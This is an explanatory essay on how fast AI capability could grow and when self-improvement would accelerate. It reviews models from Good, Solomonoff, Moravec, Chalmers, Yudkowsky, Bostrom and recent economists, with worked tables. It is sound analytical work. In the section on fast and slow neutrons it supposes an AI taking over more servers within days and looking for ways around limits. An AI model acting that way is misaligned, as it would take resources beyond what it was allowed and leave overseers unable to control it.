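# The growth rate of AI intelligence, and what a value above one would mean for self-improvement

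## What is being measured, and why the number one matters

The growth rate of AI intelligence is a loose name for any measure of how fast AI systems are becoming more capable. Researchers disagree about what counts as capability, and about whether the speed of progress or the change in that speed matters more. AI companies already use their systems to help build better ones. If that help grows quickly enough with each new system, progress could keep speeding up without more researchers or computers, and this possibility is the source of much of the interest in the growth rate. Writers often say this would begin at a value of one, but they apply that number to different quantities, and for some of those quantities one is not a meaningful threshold.

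"The growth rate of AI intelligence" can mean at least three things. The annual growth rate is the proportional rise over a year in some numerical measure of AI capability. The successor ratio is a new system's capability divided by that of the system that helped to build it. The gain ratio is one generation's percentage improvement divided by the previous generation's. If three successive systems score 100, 120 and 132, the latest successor ratio is 132/120, or 1.1, while the gain ratio is 10 per cent divided by 20 per cent, or 0.5. "Successor ratio" and "gain ratio" are labels used here, not established terms.

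### Why the units have to cancel

An annual growth rate of one, or 100 per cent, means that capability doubles every year. The same growth is about 6 per cent a month (1.06 multiplied by itself twelve times is roughly 2) and more than 100,000 per cent a decade. The rate is therefore far below one when measured in months and far above one when measured in decades, so nothing special happens when the annual rate reaches one. The threshold for a real change in the behaviour of AI progress cannot depend on the calendar, so it has to be a pure number, with no unit of time.

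Both ratios pass that test, but a successor ratio above one means only that the new system is better than its builder. Suppose an AI system helps to build one that is 10 per cent better, which helps to build one that is 5 per cent better, then 2.5 per cent, with the improvement halving every time. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of runaway machine intelligence, gives this sequence as one way the runaway could fail. Every successor ratio is above one, and the improvement never stops. Yet the product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.21, so capability levels off about 21 per cent above where it started, with most of the gain coming in the first two generations.

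This case differs from a runaway in its gain ratio, which stays at 0.5. Every series in the table starts at 100 with a first improvement of 10 per cent, and only the gain ratio varies.

| Gain ratio | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 115.5 | 118.4 | 119.9 | 120.6 |
| 1 | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | 146.4 | 161.1 |
| 1.5 | 110 | 126.5 | 155.0 | 207.3 | 312.2 |

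The three series are fairly close at the third generation, but by the tenth they have reached about 121, 259 and 54,900. When the gain ratio is exactly one, each generation improves on the last by the same percentage, and when it is above one, that percentage grows. The ratio depends on how one scores capability, which researchers dispute. Because it counts generations rather than years, it does not show how long this growth would take.

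Nuclear physics has a similar threshold. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. It depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron releases by splitting uranium atoms. While k was below one, each time Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod further out, the number of neutrons rose and then leveled off, much as capability does in the first row of the table. When they pulled the rod out far enough, k reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. If one neutron stands for one increment of improvement in AI, k corresponds to the gain ratio. Yudkowsky calls the outcome a "fizzle" when the ratio is below one, "combustion" (which resembles the steady growth of the world economy) when it is just above one, and an "explosion"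 when it is well above one.

He does not offer the pile as evidence about AI, but it shows that a process can be past the threshold and still be slow if each round takes long enough. The doubling took two minutes only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. With the same k from the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

### Good's argument

The idea of machines that build better machines is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical size for automata. Automata below that size could build only simpler machines, but above it the process could become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex than itself. In the terms above, the critical size is where the successor ratio crosses one. The statistician I. J. Good came closer to the modern idea in *Speculations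 on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), which grew out of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. He wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. lukeprog's (2012) timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces both passages.

In the best-known version of his argument, from 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

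In Chalmers's version of the argument, a machine more intelligent than any human can design a machine better than the best that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design something better than itself, and so can each successor. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, which Chalmers says he assumes for convenience. Even if it can, the steps show only that the ratio of each machine's intelligence to its predecessor's is above one. Successive gains of 10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on meet that condition, but the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent.

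Inferring an explosion from a rising series requires a further premise about the size of the steps. Chalmers named it the proportionality thesis, and Yudkowsky quotes his short form of it: a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved system can design. This means a gain ratio of at least one. Good gave no argument for the premise, and it could well be false. A post from CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, works through a case in which the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, so intelligence grows barely faster than linearly. The post describes it as very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in computer chess. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is enough to show that Good should not have called an explosion "unquestionably"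 the result.

### Helping, doing everything, and speeding up

Good's loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but authors use the term for different things. The philosopher Toby Ord applies it very broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including cases where humans do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and gains that soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Jack Clark, one of the report's two authors, has since distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects these definitions and some thirty others proposed since Good.

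*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the improvement must reach the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects further improvements. A system that became much better at legal questions but no better at AI research would not qualify. Others require the feedback to be strong enough for growth faster than exponential. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found the disagreement so confusing that they and their co-authors stopped using the term in a technical sense. This report uses Ord's broad meaning and treats the amount of human help and the effect on speed as separate questions.

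People often run three claims together: that AI helps with its own development, that AI does all of it, and that progress accelerates by itself. Nobody disputes the first. Ord lists examples going back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better methods for training neural networks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which the METR researchers wrote with seven other economists, gives the clearest definitions for the other two. Research has become *automatable* when AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company might still keep its researchers because of regulation or habit. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are sufficient to accelerate progress in AI capability without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute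 (the computing power used to train a model). The first definition does not mention acceleration, and the second allows for human labour as long as it stays fixed.

Two imaginary laboratories show how one of these claims can be true while another is false. The first hands all its research to AI, and improvements start to arrive ten times as fast. But good ideas get harder to find, so each time the efficiency of its AI doubles, the flow of improvements rises by only half. The growth rate is the flow divided by the level of efficiency, so it falls by a quarter with each doubling. Progress therefore slows from the day of full automation, and after eight doublings the growth rate is back where it was before the handover. By then the laboratory's AI is 256 times as efficient, which could matter enormously to everyone else.

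In the other laboratory, a fixed staff of people still chooses every experiment. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the flow of improvements by 2.5, so the growth rate rises by a quarter each time. This acceleration is self-sustaining even with people involved, but it might not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if AI can do only some parts of research, the fixed supply of human labour can become a bottleneck and make the acceleration temporary. Full automation would remove that bottleneck, but it would not remove a shortage of computing power for experiments or stop the problems from getting harder. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought also treats acceleration after full automation as a separate question, although it thinks such acceleration is more likely than not for AI software.

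### Elasticity and the three kinds of growth

Economists would say that the two laboratories differ in an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1 per cent more researchers make 0.5 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5. This figure is the same whether one counts discoveries by the week or by the year, so an elasticity, unlike an annual growth rate, can have a meaningful threshold. When output Y equals an input X raised to a power *a*, the elasticity is *a*. For the automated laboratory, where doubling efficiency gives 1.5 times the flow, it is log 1.5 / log 2, or about 0.58. For the laboratory with human staff, it is about 1.32.

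The efficiency in question is usually algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. A new training method that reaches the same level with half the computation doubles this efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match it at predicting text by a factor of 700, an average improvement of about 2.5 times a year. Measuring efficiency avoids having to score intelligence, but Ord remarks that a model built on this measure describes an explosion of efficiency, or of cheap AI labour, and not strictly one of intelligence.

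Write A for such a measure and Ȧ for its rate of change, the amount it gains per unit of time. Exponential growth is the case in which Ȧ is proportional to A:

Ȧ = kA

Doubling A then doubles the gain, so the percentage growth rate, Ȧ/A, stays at k forever. Money earning compound interest at a fixed 7 per cent a year grows this way, doubling about every ten years whatever the balance. Exponential growth can be slow, and it does not accelerate in the sense that matters here, because its percentage growth rate never changes.

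To allow for feedback that is weaker or stronger than this, Ord and many economists raise A to a power, here called the growth exponent and written *p*:

Ȧ = kAᵖ, and so Ȧ/A = kAᵖ⁻¹

The exponent *p* is the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A. If *p* is below one, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. At 0.5, for example, a fourfold increase in A halves the growth rate. If *p* is exactly one, A grows exponentially. If *p* is above one, the growth rate rises with A, and at 1.5 a fourfold increase in A doubles it. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as an exponent above one, where the exponent measures the combined strength of every route by which better AI leads to faster improvement. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date, which goes well beyond what Good's words imply.

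A value below one limits growth less for this exponent than for the gain ratio in the table. An exponent of 0.5 makes capability grow with the square of time, which slows in percentage terms but has no ceiling. A measure that stands at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 in successive years improves by 300, 125, 78 and 56 per cent. The gain ratios are 0.42, 0.62 and 0.72, which are all below one but approach it fast enough for capability to rise without limit. Capability is guaranteed to level off only if the gain ratio stays below one by some fixed margin. So "below one" can mean either a plateau or a slowdown, depending on which number an author is using.

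Other quantities also have a threshold at one, including the research return and the reproduction number. Economists estimate the research return from past research effort, and it crosses one at the same point as the growth exponent. The reproduction number, from Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), compares the feedback from an improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In Burtsev's model, the crossing is not tied to a particular level of capability, and rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that it has happened. The same caution applies to the growth exponent, because its definition holds outside inputs fixed and AI companies do not. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading laboratories are growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, which would raise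 capability steeply even if AI contributed nothing to its own development.

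## Early theoretical arguments, from Solomonoff to Bostrom

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff wrote equations for a feedback loop similar to the one Good had described in words in 1965, and calculated how long it would take to run away. Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on the theory of machine learning, started from the price of computing power, which was then halving about every four years. He reasoned that computer scientists were driving the price down, so machines that could do their job would make it fall faster, and cheaper computing would buy more of those machines.

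### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff used *c* for the size of the research community, human and artificial, and *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the constant yearly spending on artificial researchers. At *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole community had at the start.

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

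The upper equation adds to the community whatever the year's money buys. The lower one makes the percentage growth of *x* proportional to the number of researchers, and 0.173 is the value that gives a doubling every four years when *c* is 1. When there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, *c* is 2 and the doubling takes two years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + 0.087(c² − 1)

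Once *c* is large, doubling it roughly quadruples its rate of growth, so the growth exponent approaches two. With any spending above zero, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. By Solomonoff's calculation this takes 4.6 years if *R* is 1, about 11 years if it is 0.1 and 21.5 years if it is 0.01, so cutting the budget by 99 per cent delays it by only about 17 years.

Solomonoff also guessed in 1985 that hardware to match one human brain cost $10 million, so 10,000 such machines, his stand-in for the whole of computer science, would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce that to $100 million by 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year, *R* would be 0.1 and the infinity would come in about 2036. He thought the scientific community would very likely become a hundredfold larger within those 11 years, but he did not expect an actual infinity, which in science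 usually means that the equations are no longer valid.

The budget matters so little because Solomonoff assumed in the lower equation that each doubling of *x* takes the same amount of research, equal to four years' work by the original community. His evidence was that vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits had each arrived in time to keep prices falling. He admitted that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

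A simpler version of the argument has become better known. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are programs running on these computers, the first doubling takes two years, but it also doubles their speed, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, add up to four years. Ord credits this model to Solomonoff, but the halving steps are not in Solomonoff's essay, where researchers become more numerous rather than faster. Chalmers quotes the steps from an article that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and later marked as obsolete.

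If each doubling in the simpler version takes 50 per cent more work than the one before, rather than the same amount, the steps become 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and they sum to eight years instead of four. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every step lasts two years and there is no acceleration. If the work grows faster than that, progress slows down. Progress accelerates only if the gain in researchers' speed at each step, divided by the growth in the work required, exceeds one. Ord notes that keeping chips on their historical trend has taken increasing amounts of labour and capital, so the assumption of constant work is too generous. Whether progress accelerates depends on how fast the required work grows, and Solomonoff had no estimate of that.

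### How strong the feedback has to be

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest feedback that would still make computing power infinite at a finite date. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor, which gives this result if computers do all the research. He soon judged this too optimistic, because new ideas often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. Growth was only exponential when he made computing power proportional to knowledge, but computing power again became infinite at a finite date when he made it proportional to the square of knowledge, as it would be if both the number of computers and the power of each one grew with knowledge.

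*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) considers exponents between one and two. It shows that any exponent above one makes capability infinite in a finite time, though the closer the exponent is to one, the longer this takes. If the capability measure A starts out growing at 10 per cent a year, it becomes infinite after 10 years with an exponent of 2, after 100 years with an exponent of 1.1 and after 1,000 years with an exponent of 1.01.

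Moravec then tried functions that rise faster than A but more slowly than any power of A above the first. With Ȧ = A(1 + log A), growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of A grows exponentially, and A stays finite at every date. Squaring the bracketed term makes A infinite at a finite date again. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, a case that the power-law equation from the previous section cannot represent.

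Growth that becomes infinite in finite time can be slower for long periods than growth that never does. Suppose three measures start at 1 and initially grow at 10 per cent a year. After 20 years, the first, which grows exponentially, is about 7. The second, which has a growth exponent of 1.1, is about 9. The third, which follows Moravec's logarithmic equation, is nearly 600, though it never becomes infinite. The second overtakes the third only just before it becomes infinite at year 100, when both are far beyond anything physically possible.

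Ord restates Moravec's question in terms of generations of computers. If the *n*th generation works *n* times as fast as the first, and the first step takes two years, the steps take 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and so on. The total time grows without limit, but very slowly. A thousand generations take 15 years and a million take 29. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast, all the steps together take 3.3 years. The borderline between a finite and an unlimited total lies just above *n*, at the product *n* × log *n* × log log *n* × ….

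The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred growth without an infinity. In The Singularity Is Near's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he objected that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He proposed an equation much like Moravec's logarithmic one,

dW/dt = W + W ln W

where W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The logarithm stands for a network effect, in which each part of a network becomes more useful as the network grows, but less than proportionally. The objection to infinity is a weak reason to choose this equation, since a double exponential also runs past any physical limit within a few doublings of its exponent. Ord points out that a singular model can describe a long stretch of growth well even if something stops the process before the infinite date.

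By Kurzweil's figures, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by about 2005. But he also derived the same doubly exponential curve without a network effect, from exponential growth in spending on computing. With constant spending, those equations give only ordinary exponential growth. His data fit both explanations, so they are evidence that growth accelerated, but not that the acceleration was self-sustaining.

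### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil were modelling computing power. Chalmers, whose paper revived Good's argument among philosophers, separates a *speed explosion* of this kind from an *intelligence explosion*, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other. He also describes a case that combines them. If each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and this can go on indefinitely, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four years.

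In his 2012 paper *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter considered whether speed adds anything to intelligence. If an entire simulated world runs twice as fast, the simulated people in it notice nothing and can solve no problem that was beyond them before. An outside observer only gets the results sooner. Speed helps a mind when its surroundings do not speed up with it, because it then has more time to think before it must act. Getting results sooner may be enough for the feedback loop in AI research, but only for work done inside the computer. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a chip factory, and Ord has since proved that growth cannot be singular unless the time taken by each cycle of the loop shrinks towards zero.

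For intelligence proper, everything rests on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers gives it an exact form. Let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and let G′(x) be the intelligence of the best system that x could create. Then for any two systems a and b in the relevant class, where a is the more intelligent,

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

Under Chalmers's thesis, a designer that is 10 per cent more intelligent can create something at least 10 per cent more intelligent. If humans can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and intelligence after *n* generations is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level. At this rate, the thesis has to hold for only 49 generations to produce a hundredfold increase, which Chalmers uses as an example of superintelligence.

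G could be a narrower ability than general intelligence, such as programming, provided that better programs are better at writing programs. An explosion in programming ability would then raise other abilities only to the extent that they correlate with it, and Chalmers regards the strength of these correlations as an open question.

Without the thesis, the gains might halve each time, and intelligence would then level off, as in the previous section. Even a proof that improvement never ends would do little to support the argument, because gains that shrink more slowly may still be too small. If successive gains are 10 per cent, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, intelligence has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

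Programs that improve themselves can run out of gains very quickly. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. If it rewrote its own code, it might gain 20 per cent in speed the first time, 3 per cent the second and soon nothing. These illustrative figures give a gain ratio of 0.15. But the program can only apply the kinds of rewriting it already knows, so it falls outside what Yampolskiy calls recursive self-improvement, a term he reserves for systems that get better at finding improvements.

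Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible on an intuitive scale of intelligence. His main argument is that a fairly small difference in ability separates Alan Turing from an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. This evidence is thin because Turing also had his training and the work of earlier logicians, and because the comparison does not show whether a machine as far above Turing as Turing was above the average person would gain as much from the difference. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he thinks it more likely that people or machines would choose not to build successors.

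### Yudkowsky's fast and slow neutrons

Yudkowsky frames the open question as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking power an AI gets by using its present thinking power to improve itself. He compares this process to the Chicago pile, where *k* was 0.9946 for the "prompt" neutrons alone, which appear at the moment an atom splits. Neutrons released later raised *k* above one, so the reaction could grow only at their pace. Even so, the neutron level kept doubling and grew about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before the shutdown.

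AI development also has fast and slow routes for feedback. An AI might rewrite its software or take over more servers within days, while better chips may require a new factory. In Yudkowsky's explosion, the fast routes alone give a *k* well above one. If *k* exceeds one only when the slow routes are included, progress still accelerates, but its pace depends on the speed of construction. Unlike uranium, an AI can look for a way around whatever is keeping *k* down.

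Yudkowsky gives an argument for each of his three outcomes. Self-improvement fizzles if each equal step in performance takes several times more computation than the last, as it does in many search problems. Effort *w* then yields only log *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the yield is 6.91, and adding that to the effort raises the yield by only 0.1 per cent. For combustion, he points to the world economy, which is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they gain and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. For an explosion, he appeals to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more selection. Humans have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI could.

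None of these observations comes from a system that improves its own design. Evolution provides evidence about how hard it is to find better minds by blind search, and economic history provides evidence about what people achieve while their brains stay the same. Yudkowsky called the question an open problem and doubted that anyone could calculate the critical point as Fermi did for a nuclear pile. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns on investment, so that people could check the curves against history and rule some out.

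### Bostrom's ratio and Benthall's reply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same question as a fraction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, gives it:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Outsiders supply most of the effort at first, but the system contributes more as it becomes more capable. Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point at which the system starts to contribute more than outsiders do.

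*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) writes this as an equation. It models optimization power as aI + b, where I is the system's intelligence, aI is the system's own contribution and b is everyone else's. It models recalcitrance as gI + h, which rises linearly with intelligence.

dI/dt = (aI + b)/(gI + h)

If *g* is zero, recalcitrance is constant and intelligence eventually grows exponentially, the case Benthall identifies with Bostrom's explosion. If *g* is above zero, the two terms containing *I* come to dominate, *I* cancels out, and the gain per year approaches *a*/*g*. Intelligence then grows linearly, however large the system's share of the effort becomes. The table uses made-up values, with *a* = 0.1, *b* = 10, *h* = 1, and *g* either zero or 0.02.

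| Intelligence | Yearly gain, constant recalcitrance | Growth rate | Yearly gain, rising recalcitrance | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 110% | 9.2 | 92% |
| 100 (crossover) | 20 | 20% | 6.7 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 110 | 11% | 5.2 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,010 | 10.1% | 5.0 | 0.05% |

Even with constant recalcitrance, the growth rate falls throughout and levels off at 10 per cent, although the yearly gain rises steeply after the crossover. An AI that does most of its own development could therefore still grow at a steady exponential rate, or at a slowing rate if recalcitrance is rising. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, or if optimization power rises more than in proportion to intelligence. In general, if optimization power grows as I to the power *m* and recalcitrance as I to the power *q*, the growth exponent is *m* − *q*.

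Benthall expects recalcitrance to rise because a system will make the easy discoveries first. He assumes a linear rise for simplicity, and if recalcitrance rose only with the square root of intelligence, growth would be quadratic instead. He says the equation is "not a decisive argument". His other argument is about prediction, which he considers part of any intelligence. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, but once its calculations are perfect and run at the full speed of its hardware, it needs better hardware or outside data to improve further. This limit certainly exists, but Benthall does not estimate how far away it is. The 700-fold cut in the training time needed to match GPT-2 suggests that it can be far away.

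A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* disputes Bostrom's case for a fast rise on different grounds, arguing that his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, such as a stock of unused hardware, are one-off gains that have probably been used up already. The case must then depend on a huge increase in optimization power, part of which comes from people who become interested and join the project. Such growth may be fast, but it is not self-sustaining because it needs a continuing supply of outside effort.

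### A condition without a measurement

The arguments from Solomonoff to Bostrom show only that progress will accelerate by itself if better AI adds to research effort faster than further improvements become harder to find. Solomonoff assumed that improvements do not become harder to find, Chalmers relied on intuition, and Bostrom, as Benthall observes, gave no units for the numerator or denominator of his fraction. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers the growth assumptions scientifically implausible and argues that Chalmers and Bostrom fail to defend them. The critics did not measure how quickly AI research gets harder either, so a confident denial that progress will accelerate by itself is no better supported than Good's certainty.

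## The economic model of research returns

Economists already had an equation in which research effort competes with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain how technology improves across a whole economy, and several recent models of self-improving AI start from it:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The sign ^ means "to the power of". A is now the level of technology, Ȧ is again its rate of change, and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) sets how productive one researcher is.

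The exponent λ (lambda) is at most one because researchers working on the same problems at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) is above zero because ideas get harder to find. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI research has already used up easy gains such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by 29 per cent each time A doubles.

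Jones argued that growth stayed steady because the number of researchers kept rising. The two effects cancel when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. A then grows λ/β times as fast as L, and this ratio is the research return. If the number of researchers doubles every two years while the technology doubles every year, the research return is 2. As long as people do the research, growth can be steady even with a return below one, but the number of researchers has to grow faster than the technology.

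### Replacing the researchers

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is the computing power that runs the AI, C, multiplied by the research labour that each unit of computing power supplies. If A measures this efficiency, then L = CA, and the Jones equation becomes

Ȧ = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, δC^λ is a constant, so this equation has the form Ȧ = kAᵖ, with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above one exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when the research return, λ/β, is above one. Each doubling of A multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ and the work needed for the next doubling by 2^β. Solomonoff's assumptions amount to λ = 1 and β = 0, which is why his growth exponent approached two, the upper limit for this equation.

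A is narrower here than the usual measure of algorithmic efficiency. Training a model with less compute raises the usual measure, but it does not by itself let a company run more automated researchers. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI warns that some of its own data concern the efficiency of training rather than of running a system, and that the threshold of one does not strictly apply to those data.

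The formula L = CA also leaves out human researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include them alongside the automated ones. A 1 per cent rise in A then raises total labour by only 1 per cent times AI's share of that labour. The growth exponent becomes 1 − β plus λ times that share. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, AI has to supply more than about 83 per cent of the research labour for the exponent to exceed one.

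### Two meanings of r, and how fast "above one" is

Authors use the letter *r* for two different numbers in this model. Ord's *r* is the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β. Epoch AI uses *r* for the research return, λ/β, as earlier work on economic growth did. Converting one into the other requires also knowing λ or β. A research return of 3 corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.4 if λ is 0.6, and to 1.2 if λ is 0.3. An *r* of zero means steady linear progress in Ord's convention, but in Epoch AI's it means that extra researchers achieve nothing.

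The table keeps β at 0.5 and varies λ. One unit of time is how long A takes to double for the first time after AI has taken over the research.

| λ | Research return | Growth exponent | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 19% longer | 24.6 | never |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 13.9 | never |
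| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | the same | 10 | never |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 | 3.4 |

When λ is 0.6, successive doublings take 1, 0.93, 0.87 and so on times as long as the first, for a total of about 15 times its length. If the first doubling took six months, the model would reach infinity in about seven and a half years. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take 3.7 years, compared with five years at a constant pace. A return above one can therefore mean quite slow acceleration. A return of 0.8 is below the threshold, but the same thousandfold improvement would take only a little over three years longer than at a constant pace.

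The handover to AI could have a larger effect than anything in the table, because it could increase the amount of research labour almost at once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. If research labour increased a hundredfold and λ were 0.4, research would speed up about sixfold, so a doubling that used to take six months would take about one. With a research return of 0.8, each later doubling would take longer than the one before, but a thousandfold improvement would still arrive in about 13 months. In the first year, the size of the initial jump may therefore matter more than whether the research return is above one, the threshold for progress to keep speeding up.

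### Adding up the loops

The Jones equation contains only two routes by which a better A can speed up improvement, and a realistic model has more. Cunningham and colleagues give a rule that covers any number of routes. Each link in a feedback loop has an elasticity. Their rule multiplies the elasticities along each loop and adds the products, and progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds one.

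With automated research, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the direct effect of A on its own improvement has a strength of 1 − β, or 0.5. The loop through research labour has a strength of 1 × 0.6, or 0.6, because a 1 per cent rise in A gives 1 per cent more labour, which makes progress 0.6 per cent faster. The total is 1.1, the same as the growth exponent. If a 1 per cent rise in A gave only 0.5 per cent more labour, the loop's strength would fall to 0.3 and the total to 0.8.

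Researchers can apply the rule without knowing exactly how people, AI and computing power combine, as long as they can measure how research speed responds to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that the strength of the loop is currently below the threshold but rising.

The elasticities can also change as AI improves, so a total above one today may lead only to what the paper calls a "growth spurt". Suppose the cost of running an AI system has two equal parts, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even eliminating that part would make the system only twice as efficient. A low ceiling on performance has the same effect. Software that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can at best double its speed. The paper predicts that AI will help most where researchers can check an improvement cheaply, as when they make an existing model run faster,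 and less where checking is expensive, as with a new model design. If so, AI research could go through several spurts, each ending when the work that AI has not sped up becomes the main bottleneck.

### Several technologies at once

Even if the research return for software is below one, a wider system could still accelerate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, AI software helps engineers design better chips, which run more AI. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

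Two technologies can accelerate together even if neither would alone. In a made-up example, software has a growth exponent of 0.9 by itself and chips have one of 0.8, and a 1 per cent improvement in either raises the rate of gain in the other by 0.2 per cent. The combined exponent, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of elasticities, is then about 1.06. If the cross-effects were 0.1 per cent instead, it would be about 0.96 and growth would slow down. For the pair to accelerate, the product of the cross-effects has to exceed the product of the two exponents' shortfalls from one, here 0.1 × 0.2.

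In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate only 5 per cent of research in other sectors. The model reaches infinity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, and the six years begin only once that has happened. Growth in this model may depend on more chips and more money, so it could be explosive without being self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to run more slowly than the loop through software.

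### A shortage of computing power

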